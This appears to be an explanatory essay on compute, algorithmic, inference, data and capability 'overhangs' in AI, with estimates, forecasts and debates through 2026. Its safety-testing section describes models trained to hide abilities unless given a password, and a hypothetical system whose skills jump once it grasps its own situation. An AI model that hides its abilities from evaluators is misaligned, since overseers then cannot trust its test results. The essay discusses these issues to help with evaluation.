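In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, its proposal for a deal between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and put them in data centres that both could audit. The plan would pause software progress from about 2030, but the amount of computing power would continue to rise.

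Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wood. It usually calls the danger "dry tinder", but it also warns of "an increasing overhang of software techniques" and considers what to do "as the compute overhang grows".

Forethought's calculation starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute has grown by a factor of 10<sup>*n*</sup> when the deal fails, then

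speed-up = 5<sup>*n*</sup>

By 2033 compute would be about 100 times greater, so *n* is 2 and the explosion would be 25 times faster. By 2040 compute would be about 10,000 times greater, so *n* is 4 and the explosion would be 625 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The software overhang comes from a different part of the plan. Companies could still invent algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the forbidden algorithms at once.

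How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. If an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and is 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't do much more harm. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, the deal could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent by supplying the missing compute.

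A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* thought the speed-up was too large, since extra compute doesn't shorten an experiment that takes a week. Compressing a year into a day would require avoiding nearly every such delay immediately. This is a convincing objection to the 2040 figure, but an explosion that took a month instead of a year would still be dangerous.

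Plan A would guard against cheating by putting American data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. If either country cheated, the other would destroy its data centres. Forethought doubts that a government would go through with this, because it would lose its own data centres in return, along with factories and robots that might by then make up most of the physical economy, and the cheater would still be ahead.

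Forethought leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly, because a government that later wants more compute can build it, but few would willingly destroy existing data centres. Forethought accepts that this approach has drawbacks. Software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware, and adding compute is probably a safer way to make AI more capable, because developers could run large models whose reasoning people can read.

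### The argument over pacing

Also in July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the letter for distinguishing pacing from a pause, slowdown or shutdown. If pacing means that development continues at a limited speed, developers would keep learning from new models and have less catching up to do than after a pause.

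But unused capacity can also build up under a rule that slows AI development without pausing it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests several options, including requiring companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. That leaves 5 percent for making AI more capable. If a government suddenly dropped the rule, a company could devote up to 20 times as much compute to that work without buying more chips. The company would also have had good reason to keep buying chips while the rule was in force, because it would still have been earning money from its customers.

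The AI Futures Project recognises the problem without calling it an overhang. It warns that an international agreement could produce "dry tinder" and that the "excess compute" could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolved. It is less concerned about rules within one country, which it expects to gain at most a year or so if China doesn't adopt similar ones.

Not everyone discussing a pause in 2026 listed overhang as an objection. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz gave three basic objections to halting immediately: coordination is too hard, AI's benefits are too great to give up, and AI won't become powerful enough to need a halt.

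In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that he wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman, who in 2023 had favoured reaching AGI early partly to avoid a compute overhang, said he agreed that the frontier needed pacing.

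## What are algorithmic, inference and data overhangs?

While a rule holds back the largest training runs, researchers can keep finding better methods, so methods can build up as well as chips. Forethought warned of this as an overhang of software techniques. Writers also use "inference overhang" for the case where a developer has enough machines to run thousands of copies of the model it has just trained, and "data overhang" for the case where useful training material exists that no model has learned from.

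The names can be misleading because a hardware overhang is a surplus of hardware, but "algorithmic overhang" usually means that hardware is plentiful and the algorithms are poor.

### Better methods for the same computers

LessWrong's wiki page *Computing Overhang* existed by October 2012, according to its revision history. It suggests that with good enough algorithms, people could run AGI on a small fraction of the easily available hardware. The result could be an intelligence explosion, or an enormous number of AGIs copied onto computers everywhere.

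In Shulman and Sandberg's software-limited argument, the hardware is also ready before the software, but they imagined software that doesn't work at all until somebody has the right idea. The wiki's definition also covers software that already works but wastes most of the computing power it uses, so a program could be in daily use for years and still leave an overhang of this kind.

The wiki's example is the production-planning problem that Sotala also used. Solving it would have taken 82 years with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003, after algorithms had improved by a factor of about 43,000 and hardware by about 1,000. If the two factors are independent, a 1988 computer running the algorithms of 2003 could have solved this problem in about 17 hours, 43,000 times faster than with the algorithms known in 1988.

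The page also gives a reason to expect something similar for general intelligence. Estimates at the time put computers powerful enough to simulate a whole brain at least a decade away. But the brain evolved for survival, not to run well on computers, so its methods are unlikely to be the most efficient ones for AI. This is a reasonable argument that an AI could need less computing power than a simulated brain, but it doesn't show how much less.

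The terminology is unsettled, and "algorithmic overhang" can have opposite meanings. Bostrom used "algorithm overhang" in 2014 for a situation in which algorithms have accumulated. The LessWrong post *Prediction we are in an algorithmic overhang* uses the more common sense, in which good algorithms are missing. It links to a post by Steven Byrnes that calls the same situation a "hardware overhang". A commenter thought that one could justify either name but not both, and suggested the clearer "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms overhang".

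A reader of *Taboo “compute overhang”* listed some of their uses of the term, and several fit the algorithmic sense. These included the chance that a couple of hackers in a garage could make a breakthrough, instead of only the top hundred laboratories, the likelihood that researchers had missed easy improvements, and whether controls on computing power could change the course of AI research at all. If good enough methods would let people build AGI on a few ordinary machines, a government that watches only the largest data centres would miss it.

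The argument has continued in recent years, not always with the word. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the Forethought work on automated AI research, argue that once AI does this research, improvements could feed on each other fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* contains a formula that makes the connection to overhangs clear:

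number of copies = *A* × *K* / *c*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is the computing power available for running AIs, and *c* is the computing power that one copy of an AI needed when *A* was 1. In this version, the AIs themselves find the missing methods. Suppose a company's machines can run 1,000 AI researchers, and these researchers make the algorithms twice as efficient. The same machines can then run 2,000 researchers, who look for the next improvement.

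One objection is that better AI algorithms have so far coincided with rapidly rising investment in the computers that train and run models, according to data cited in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*. A developer that finds a way to get the same model from a tenth of the chips can train a better model on all of them. If developers do this, spare hardware doesn't accumulate. Epoch AI allows that demand could eventually level off, as it did for smartphones and personal computers.

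This is a good reason to doubt that large numbers of AI chips will ever sit idle for lack of an algorithm. It does less to rule out a jump, because chips that are busy with one method can switch to a better one as soon as somebody installs the new software. The more chips people have bought by then, the larger the effect will be.

### How much was hidden in old chess computers?

An overhang that depends on undiscovered methods is hard to measure, so the usual approach is to look back at a problem where today's methods are known and older computers are well documented. Chess suits this because Elo ratings measure players' strength. A player rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of the time.

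In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov using the equivalent of about 1.5 trillion instructions a second. In 2003 a program called Deep Junior played at his level on a computer capable of about 15 billion. Muehlhauser and Salamon cited the comparison in their 2012 chapter, concluding that chess algorithms had become 100 times more efficient in six years. This figure is rough because Deep Blue did much of its work on 480 special-purpose chess chips, and Moravec estimated their equivalent in ordinary instructions at 1 trillion to 3 trillion a second. That range would put the gain between about 70 and 200 times.

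*Measuring hardware overhang*, a LessWrong post of August 2020, reports a more careful test. It estimates how well Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, would have played on old computers. The test limited how many positions Stockfish could examine in a game, rather than running it on old machines. This has much the same effect, because a slower computer examines fewer positions in the same thinking time.

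The author then simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish, slowed-down versions of itself, and a series of older programs, which put them all on one rating scale. The author used old benchmark results to estimate how fast a computer had to be to examine a given number of positions, and roughly when such computers went on sale. The author thought the estimates of computing power were probably accurate to within 20 percent, and the dates to within two years.

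| Computer | Stockfish 8's rating |
|---|---|
| Modern machine, 2019 | About 3,400 |
| Ordinary desktop computer, 1997 | About 3,000 |
| Desktop computer with a 486 processor, 1994 | About 2,850, Kasparov's level in 1997 |

The 1997 figure comes from the author's follow-up post, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). Stockfish reached Kasparov's level at about 68 million instructions a second, and the 486 could run 70 million. If somebody had written Stockfish in 1994, a desktop computer could have matched the world champion three years before a supercomputer beat him.

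Comparing Stockfish with the leading programs of each period, the author estimated the overhang at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of between 100 and 1,000 in computing power. Compared with Deep Blue's 1.5 trillion instructions, the factor would be more than 20,000, though this again depends on how many instructions the chess chips are counted as equal to. The gap shrinks on computers older than the 486, because a very slow machine can't do much with any method. The author suspected that future improvements would also run into this limit, and guessed that the gain on old machines would stay below a factor of 1,000.

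### What can chess tell us about general AI?

The experiment does show that an algorithmic overhang can be large and go unnoticed. A 486 bought in 1994 could play chess at world-champion level, but neither its owner nor the best chess programmers knew it.

The chess example doesn't show that an overhang like this gets released suddenly. Programmers took more than twenty years of gradual improvements to get from the programs of 1994 to Stockfish 8, and chess players saw the machines getting steadily better. The programmers also had ever faster computers to test each change on. Some of Stockfish's methods may have been impossible to find with 1994 hardware, even though that hardware could have run them. In that case, one clever person couldn't have written a program as good as Stockfish 8 in 1994, because finding the methods required better computers.

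A gain in efficiency also does not bring a proportional gain in ability. Going from the 2019 machine to the 486 cut Stockfish's computing power by a factor of about 1,500 and its rating by about 550 points, or roughly 50 points for each halving. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy shows that the best computer ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially. At that rate of 50 points per halving, a method that is 1,000 times more efficient adds about 500 points, enough to score about 95 percent against the old version.

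No one knows whether general intelligence follows a similar curve. Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so a programmer can test a change to a chess program by having it play a few thousand games. Most human work has no such test, so researchers may have left more improvements undiscovered, or they may find them more slowly.

Modern AI also uses neural networks, which depend heavily on particular kinds of hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* tested Leela Chess Zero, a program based on a neural network, and found that it lost strength on slow computers faster than Stockfish did. Some of the larger networks might not run on the old machines at all, because they need too much memory. The post argues that some hardware can't do a task whatever the algorithm: "You just can't run a self-driving car on an Atari." It concludes that if AGI needs chips with a great deal of memory, most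 of the world's older computers will be useless to it, and the overhang will be smaller until manufacturers make more of the right chips.

### How many copies could the training machines run?

In an inference overhang, the developer already has enough machines to run many copies of the model, because it needed them for training, and lacks only the finished model. It doesn't need to discover a new method.

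It's hard to say who first used the phrase "inference overhang", but the idea is older, and Gwern used it in the 2020 debates about GPT-3. The reader of the AI Impacts blog who compared the chips for training and running GPT-4 also expected the mismatch to grow. A model three times larger takes about nine times as much compute to train, since it also needs more text, but only about three times as much to run.

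Suppose a hypothetical model takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, the amount the United States' AI Diffusion Framework used to identify models that needed special controls (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Suppose also that training takes 100 days and that one copy of the finished model needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second to work at about a person's pace.

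1. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds.
2. Dividing 10<sup>26</sup> by 8.64 million gives about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, which is how fast the training machines must have been working.
3. Dividing that by 10<sup>15</sup> gives about 12,000 copies.

If the copies work around the clock, they put in about two million hours a week, as much as 50,000 people with 40-hour jobs. The formula is

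copies = *C* / (*T* × *r*)

where *C* is the training compute, *T* is the length of the training run and *r* is the computing power that one copy needs. Spreading the same training over 200 days would take half as many machines, and so leave room for half as many copies. The number that matters most is *r*, which nobody knows for a human-level AI:

| Operations a second for one copy | Copies on the same machines |
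|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | About 120,000 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | About 12,000 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | About 1,200 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | About 120 |

LessWrong user devrandom got a much higher number from a real model in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024). Meta trained Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 24,000 GPUs. Each of those GPUs can run the model at about 2,000 tokens a second, enough for 50 copies at 40 tokens a second each, so the whole cluster can run 1.2 million copies. Devrandom assumed that the ratio would be similar for an AGI, and thought that a million AGIs working together might amount to a superintelligence as soon as training ended.

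Most replies were about whether a million copies would add up to that. One reader doubted that a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 could do what a GPT-7 would do. Another pointed out that identical copies might share the same blind spots. A third asked why the AGIs would spend their time on AI research if other work paid better, and if none did, why more of the world's 8 billion people weren't already doing AI research.

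Devrandom answered that identical copies can all receive the same improvement at once. A supporter suggested that the copies could do their ordinary jobs and send new or difficult examples to a few thousand central GPUs. Those GPUs would keep training on the examples and send out small updates, so no copy would ever be more than a few hours behind. People can't share improvements this way, so the copies would have an advantage even if they were no more intelligent than their users. But the updates would make them better informed, which isn't the same as making them a superintelligence.

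The figure of a million copies also depends on what counts as a copy. Windows on Theory's *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) cautions against assuming that we can clone an AI any number of times, since the models of the time needed dozens of GPUs just to store their parameters. But one stored model can work on many requests at once. A rough estimate in *We Do Not Have Enough Compute*, by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, is that 100,000 recent GPUs could hold 6,000 to 10,000 copies of a model with 500 billion parameters but handle 250,000 to 500,000 requests at the same time. Counting stored models therefore gives a much smaller overhang than counting the tasks they can work on.

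A developer also can't freely trade the number of copies for speed. In Bostrom's definition of a hardware overhang, the copies run "at great speed", but one copy of a large model runs across many chips that must constantly exchange messages. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, the delay in these messages is a critical limit on how fast a model can produce text. Devrandom pointed to a specialised chip that ran a single copy of a 70-billion-parameter model at 300 tokens a second instead of 40. That gain of about seven times is useful, but a developer can't turn 12,000 copies into one that thinks 12,000 times as fast.

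In a reply on the AI Impacts blog, a reader argued that the absolute cost of running a copy matters more than the ratio of training cost to running cost. But the reader thought the mismatch was worth noticing because, after a single training run, an ability that nobody had before could be available on a large scale to anyone with the model's parameters, whether the developer or a thief.

### What if each copy has to think for a long time?

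*Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, a 2021 LessWrong post, responded to people who assumed that the first human-level model would change the world almost at once because copies would be cheap. GPT-3 then cost 6 cents for 750 words. If a model had 1,000 times as many parameters and the price rose in proportion, 750 words would cost $60, about what a good human writer charges. The post argued that a sudden economic transformation would need models much cheaper or much smarter than people, and probably more copies than there are people. Running billions of copies would mean building many new supercomputers first.

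Readers disputed the price. One said that hardware performing 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second rented for well under $1 an hour, and estimated that this was enough for a model about 1,000 times more demanding than GPT-3. On these figures, OpenAI was charging roughly 250 times what the hardware cost. Others attributed the difference to profit, staff and monitoring costs, and the higher price of renting hardware on demand. The author accepted that the lower figure was probably more realistic, but still thought that a shortage of supercomputers would cause delays if human-level AI came within about ten years.

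Another argument was about *distillation*, training a small model to imitate a large one. One reader thought the most reliable way to get a cheap small model was to start with an expensive large one. The author cited research in which a model a fifth of the size lost most of what the large one had gained. The reader replied that, in the same research, a model 1 percent of the size kept a third of the gain. These results suggest that distillation helps a lot when a slightly worse model will do, and much less when the task needs the large model's full ability.

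The post's $60 figure was for a hypothetical bigger model, and its author was unsure whether efficiency gains would outweigh the things that might make running AI more expensive. Another important source of cost since then is that developers now train models to write out long reasoning before they answer, which improves their results on hard problems but takes computing power for every word.

In the example above, suppose that a copy needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second if it writes only its answers. If it has to write ten times as much text to get a job right, it needs 10<sup>16</sup> to keep up the same pace, and the training machines can run 1,200 copies instead of 12,000. If it has to write 100 times as much, they can run 120. At the 2021 reader's price for hardware, each copy would then cost up to $1,000 an hour, more than most lawyers. The developer could show that the AI was as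 good as a person at many jobs, but there would be hardly any overhang on the day it finished training.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Harder tasks often need more steps, and reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more of those steps into each token the model produces. Developers can spread the one-time cost of training over all their users, but the extra steps add to the cost of each use. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued from such costs that AI progress will slow substantially, because developers will have to rely on giving models more time to think, which doesn't make them smarter at each step.

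Epoch AI answers that the computing power needed to run a model at any fixed level of ability falls fast. If it fell tenfold a year, a hypothetical rate, machines that could run 120 copies on the first day could run 1,200 after one year and 12,000 after two. The overhang would then arrive gradually, and people would have some time to see what the first copies could do. That seems likelier than a million copies overnight, at least for models that have to think at length. A model that reached human level without writing out its reasoning would be closer to devrandom's case.

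Devrandom assumes that a training cluster is free once training ends, but a developer that has just trained its best model will usually want the cluster to train the next one, which leaves fewer chips to run copies. The developer can still choose to run copies, and would probably want to if the copies were good at AI research, so the competing demand for chips limits the overhang without removing it.

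### Unused training material

Writers applied "overhang" to knowledge and data well before language models became important. Yudkowsky did so in 2008, and Bostrom wrote of a "content overhang" in 2014. It's unclear who first used the term "data overhang".

The extension to training data fits a general argument in the LessWrong post *AI overhangs depend on whether algorithms, compute and data are substitutes or complements*. The post borrows a distinction from economics. Workers and sewing machines are *complements* because each is useful only with the other, so a clothes factory with five workers and five machines gains nothing from a sixth machine. Meat burgers and plant-based burgers are *substitutes* because having more of one reduces the need for the other. The post argues that the idea of an overhang makes sense only if the inputs to AI development, such as data, computing power and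 algorithms, are complements. If they were substitutes, extra amounts of one input would replace the others instead of sitting unused.

For data and the size of a model, the author relies on a formula from DeepMind's work on a language model called Chinchilla:

loss = *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup> + *E*

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first two terms are each 0.2. Making the model bigger can remove only the first 0.2, and adding text can remove only the second. A developer with a vast amount of good text and a small model would therefore have a data overhang, and could use the extra text by training a bigger model on a bigger computer. The author didn't calculate exactly how far data and parameters can replace each other, but judged from a graph that they are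 closer to complements than substitutes.

Even here, it is unclear which input the overhang should be named after. The author writes that making one input more productive creates an overhang "in whichever factor you didn't invest in". In the clothes factory, this would mean that buying more sewing machines creates an overhang of workers, though most people would say the machines have piled up.

A data overhang is possible if better algorithms can substitute for more text, but that is also the best reason to doubt one. If researchers find a method that learns as much from a tenth of the text, a large store of unused text may be worth very little by the time anyone uses it.

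## When did capability overhang mean abilities hidden inside a model?

In November 2022 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that language models had a "capabilities overhang" because they could do far more than people realised. In this sense, an overhang is the set of abilities that a finished model already has but that nobody has yet found the right way to ask for.

In *Import AI 310*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2022) commented on a list of 137 "emergent" abilities that the researcher Jason Wei had collected. These are tasks that smaller models do very badly and larger ones suddenly do much better, such as arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions on college medicine. Clark pointed out that people knew about these abilities only because somebody had built a test for each one. He argued that there must be many more that nobody had thought to test, and these were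 the overhang. He called the techniques for exploring models "very juvenile".

It's a reasonable inference, but the list can't show whether ten abilities were still undiscovered or ten thousand.

### Earlier versions and a wider audience

Clark wrote that the overhang "just gets more and more significant everywhere you look", as if his readers already knew the phrase, so this probably wasn't its first use. The idea is certainly older. Gwern argued in 2020 that prompting can prove that a model has some piece of knowledge but can't prove that it lacks it. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, warned that the usual ways of testing models might miss some of their new abilities.

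Clark had written about the problem earlier in 2022 without using the phrase. He co-wrote *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), which argues that nobody can predict which particular skills a larger model will have, even where scaling laws hold. In August, Clark (2022) wrote on Twitter that developers therefore have to find a model's unwanted abilities between training and release. He thought this was extremely difficult and "possibly intractable".

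In December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the journalist James Vincent quoted Clark and explained "capability overhang" on the technology site *The Verge*. He defined it as skills latent in AI systems that researchers hadn't begun to investigate. Vincent described a friend who worked in higher education and had never formally learned to code. Within days of ChatGPT's release, the friend used it to write a small program for a spreadsheet, which saved him a few hours at work.

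But researchers already knew such models could write code. The model behind ChatGPT was an upgrade of GPT-3, which OpenAI had been selling to software developers, and Vincent himself thought the bottleneck had been accessibility. His article therefore covered two kinds of unused ability: abilities nobody had found, and abilities specialists knew about but the public couldn't easily use. AI companies later used the phrase mainly for the second kind.

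Clark still meant the first kind when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In a remark that the programmer Willison (2023) collected, Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything GPT-4 could do. He said people would discover this together over the coming years, and that until then nobody would know all the ways to misuse the model.

### How can a model's makers not know what it can do?

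A language model's developer trains it to predict the next piece of text, and the text includes recipes, legal arguments, computer code and conversations in Italian. A model that learns to continue all of these will pick up many skills that nobody programmed, and the developer then has to find out what they are by testing it. The programmers of an accounting package, by contrast, can list its functions because they wrote each one.

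Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* records an example from Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research. While OpenAI was training GPT-3, its staff were surprised to find that the model could speak Italian and write Python code. After the release, they learned from a user's tweet that it could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei thought that developers would discover some abilities only by letting a million people use the model.

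People can bring out a hidden ability in several ways:

- **A different prompt.** Testers often show a model a few solved examples before giving it a problem. Reynolds and McDonell found that GPT-3 could do significantly better with a well-written prompt and no examples. They concluded that in these cases the examples mainly help the model locate a task it has already learned. A bilingual clerk who finds a French letter on her desk may not know whether to file it or translate it. Two translated letters beside it would tell her what to do, but they wouldn't teach her French.
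- **Better software around the model.** Engineers call this a *scaffold*. It might divide a long job into parts, let the model run commands on a computer, and show it the results so that it can correct its mistakes.
- **A little more training.** Developers call this *fine-tuning*. They adjust a finished model's parameters using a relatively small set of examples.

Fine-tuning makes it hard to say what counts as hidden, because there's no obvious number of examples at which it stops revealing a skill and starts teaching one. If a model learns to answer medical questions in Swahili from fifty examples, the medical knowledge and most of the Swahili must already have been in the model. If it needs ten million examples, both may have come from the fine-tuning.

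None of these methods requires another huge training run, so an ability can spread quickly once somebody finds it. If someone posts a better prompt online, everyone with access to the model can use it the same day. An algorithmic overhang usually takes longer to exploit, because developers may have to train a new model with the better method.

### A score that quadrupled

The best-known case is a 2022 experiment on arithmetic. Researchers gave a version of GPT-3 a problem about a juggler with 16 balls, half of them golf balls and half of the golf balls blue. When they asked only for the number of blue golf balls, the model answered 8. When they added "Let's think step by step", it worked out that 8 of the balls were golf balls and 4 of those were blue.

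*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) gives the scores on two collections of such problems. On MultiArith, the added sentence raised the model's accuracy from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. On GSM8K, a harder collection, accuracy rose from 10.4 to 40.7 percent. The model was the same with and without the added sentence.

A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token it writes. If it has to answer immediately, it must do all the arithmetic in very few tokens. Writing out the steps lets it do more calculation and use its earlier results. Even with the prompt, the model got about six in ten of the GSM8K problems wrong, so the prompt revealed a real but unreliable skill.

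Matuschak writes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that research on chain-of-thought prompting appeared 19 months after the paper that introduced GPT-3. He treats this as a case of people discovering only then that a public model was much more capable than they had thought.

The delay may be a little misleading, because the arithmetic experiment used a newer version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The 2020 original may have had less hidden ability. People also disagree about how the method spread. Some believe that players of AI Dungeon, a text game that used GPT-3, knew about it years before most researchers did. Others think it became popular only when models became good enough to benefit from it.

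Poor prompts can also hide the improvement that comes with making models larger. Google tested models of several sizes on Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth. With the standard prompt, models of every size scored about 50 percent, the same as guessing. With a step-by-step prompt, the scores rose smoothly with size, from about 45 percent to nearly 100.

### Is there still much to find?

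Models now reason at length without being asked, so adding a sentence to the prompt probably reveals much less hidden ability than it did in 2022. Attention has moved to scaffolds, the software built around a model.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 438*, described a "cyber-AI capability overhang" after researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI compared people with AI systems at finding security weaknesses. Ten professionals and several AI systems searched a real university network of about 8,000 computers. The professionals found 49 different weaknesses in total, between 3 and 13 each. The researchers built a scaffold called ARTEMIS, in which one AI supervisor can create any number of assistants and a separate component checks their findings. Clark reported that ARTEMIS performed at the level of the professionals, and that some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared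 with $60 for a human tester.

He concluded that current AI systems are "under-elicited", meaning that people haven't yet drawn out all their abilities. He expected people who manage others well to be good at drawing out these abilities too, because a scaffold does some of a manager's work.

The comparison doesn't isolate hidden ability very well. Two of the other systems, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task, and a third, Incalmo, stalled early, so none of the three found anything. A refusal reflects what a model's developer wants it to do, which may be much less than it can do. The experiment is good evidence that the software around a model matters a lot, but Clark doesn't give scores for one model with and without ARTEMIS.

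In a discussion of the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a commenter doubted that elaborate scaffolds add much. On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, Claude 4 Opus scored 67 percent with a very simple scaffold, compared with 74 percent for the better result. The post's author replied that programming scaffolds such as Cursor and Claude Code exist for a reason, and that their makers don't advertise SWE-bench scores.

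Both could be right. SWE-bench consists of separate, well-defined tasks that a model may be able to finish with little help, while a scaffold might help most in long projects, which the benchmark doesn't cover. But a gain of seven points is small compared with the fourfold gain of 2022, which suggests that the size of the overhang depends heavily on the task and that developers can use up much of it.

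### Why this worries people who test for safety

A company that wants to know whether its new model is dangerous has testers try dangerous tasks with it before release. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure could mean either that it can't or that the testers haven't found the right way to ask.

If a rule had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 30 percent on GSM8K, the GPT-3 version in the experiment would have been exempt with its score of 10.4 percent. The same model would have needed the safeguards as soon as somebody thought of the extra sentence, which raised its score to 40.7 percent. The same thing could happen with a test of a dangerous ability such as hacking. Testers could allow a margin for error, but in this case the score with the extra sentence was about four times the score without it.

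A company that runs the model on its own computers can still add safeguards or withdraw it, unless it has also published the model's parameters, because then other people already have copies.

Matuschak thought such cases might make reliable testing before release impossible. He pointed readers to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023). One of its points is that brief interactions with these models are often misleading. They can make a model look more capable than it is as well as less, since it may get a few impressive answers right by luck or because it saw similar ones in training.

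Some safety researchers used "capability overhang" in a more alarming sense, for a system whose skills improve steadily while one missing skill holds many of them back. When the system gains that skill, the others quickly become much more useful. The missing skill might be an understanding of its own situation, including that it is an AI and how people train and use it, which would let it plan better. Because its abilities could jump without any further training, safety methods that work by training the system further would have no chance to take effect.

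*The Elicitation Game* tests how well evaluators can draw out a model's hidden abilities. It trained language models to show certain abilities only when given a password, then tried to bring out those abilities without it. Fine-tuning worked best. Giving the models solved examples, or writing the beginning of their answers for them, worked fairly well. Changing the models' internal calculations while they ran wasn't effective.

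This suggests that a test using only prompts can miss a lot, and that evaluators should also be allowed to fine-tune the model. But these researchers knew what to look for because they had hidden it themselves. Someone testing an ordinary model doesn't know which abilities it has, and an ability that nobody deliberately hid might be easier or harder to bring out than one behind a password.

Searching harder for hidden abilities can also cause problems. After step-by-step prompting became widely known, AI companies trained their models to reason that way, which made the models considerably more capable. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* describes the resulting dilemma for outside testers, who create false confidence if they don't draw out the relevant abilities and help make AI more powerful if they draw them out publicly. Testers can partly avoid this by reporting their results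 privately to the developer or a government, but then other people can't check the results.

### Unhobbling

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described something similar in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought models learn a lot of raw ability in training but are "hobbled" in ways that keep people from using it, and he called removing these limits "unhobbling". His examples include step-by-step reasoning, scaffolds, access to tools, and training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant.

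Clark emphasised abilities that nobody could foresee, whereas Aschenbrenner wrote mostly about obvious limits. In 2024, for example, it was clear that a chatbot would be more useful if it could operate a computer. He therefore treated unhobbling as a source of progress that people could include in forecasts, alongside more computing power and better algorithms.

Aschenbrenner did use the word "overhang", but for something narrower. His "test-time compute overhang" meant that models could use far more computing power on a single problem than they did. He estimated that models at the time could think usefully for a few hundred tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of human work. If they learned to use millions of tokens coherently, that would be like working for months. This overhang was computing power that models hadn't yet learned to use, as in Yudkowsky's original argument about hardware.

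### A gap with no stated cause

Clark also described a different kind of hidden ability in the newsletter that covered ARTEMIS. He had asked Claude Code to build a predator-prey simulation, and it took about five minutes. He remembered spending several weeks on a similar program ten years earlier. He thought most people never see AI do anything like this because they lack the time, curiosity or affordable access to try it.

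He didn't call this an overhang, but it's easy to see why other people would. "Capability overhang" is a gap between what a model can do and what people get out of it, whatever the cause. In 2022 the cause was usually that nobody had found the right prompt, but the gap is just as wide when an office worker has never opened the program.

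## How did AI companies come to use capability overhang for slow adoption?

By the end of 2025, the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI were talking mostly about the gap between what AI models could do and what office workers used them for. Specialists already knew that the models could write software or analyse a contract, but most people weren't using them for either. It's unclear which company leader first called this gap an overhang. Several began to talk about it in public in December 2025, but Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, probably used the idea earlier. According to Fintool, he said in February 2026 that he had been "diatribing about" it inside and outside the company for some time.

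OpenAI had already made the complaint without using the word "overhang". In a late 2025 blog post, the company wrote that most people still saw AI as chatbots and better search, though it could solve problems that used to take experts hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice*. The Decoder guessed that OpenAI was thinking of its recent results in mathematics and coding olympiads. Few people need to solve olympiad problems at work, so those results are better evidence of what the models can do than of what the public is missing.

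### An old model in a new product

In December 2025, Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott told start-up founders in San Francisco that they were sitting on a "gigantic capability overhang". According to *Microsoft CTO to AI startups* (Bishop, 2025), he meant that AI systems could do far more than most apps built on them, so founders should stop waiting for better models.

His example was ChatGPT. The model behind it was "pretty old" when OpenAI released the product, and he said nobody, himself included, had predicted that it might be worth a trillion dollars. Vincent noted at the time that the main thing missing had been easy access.

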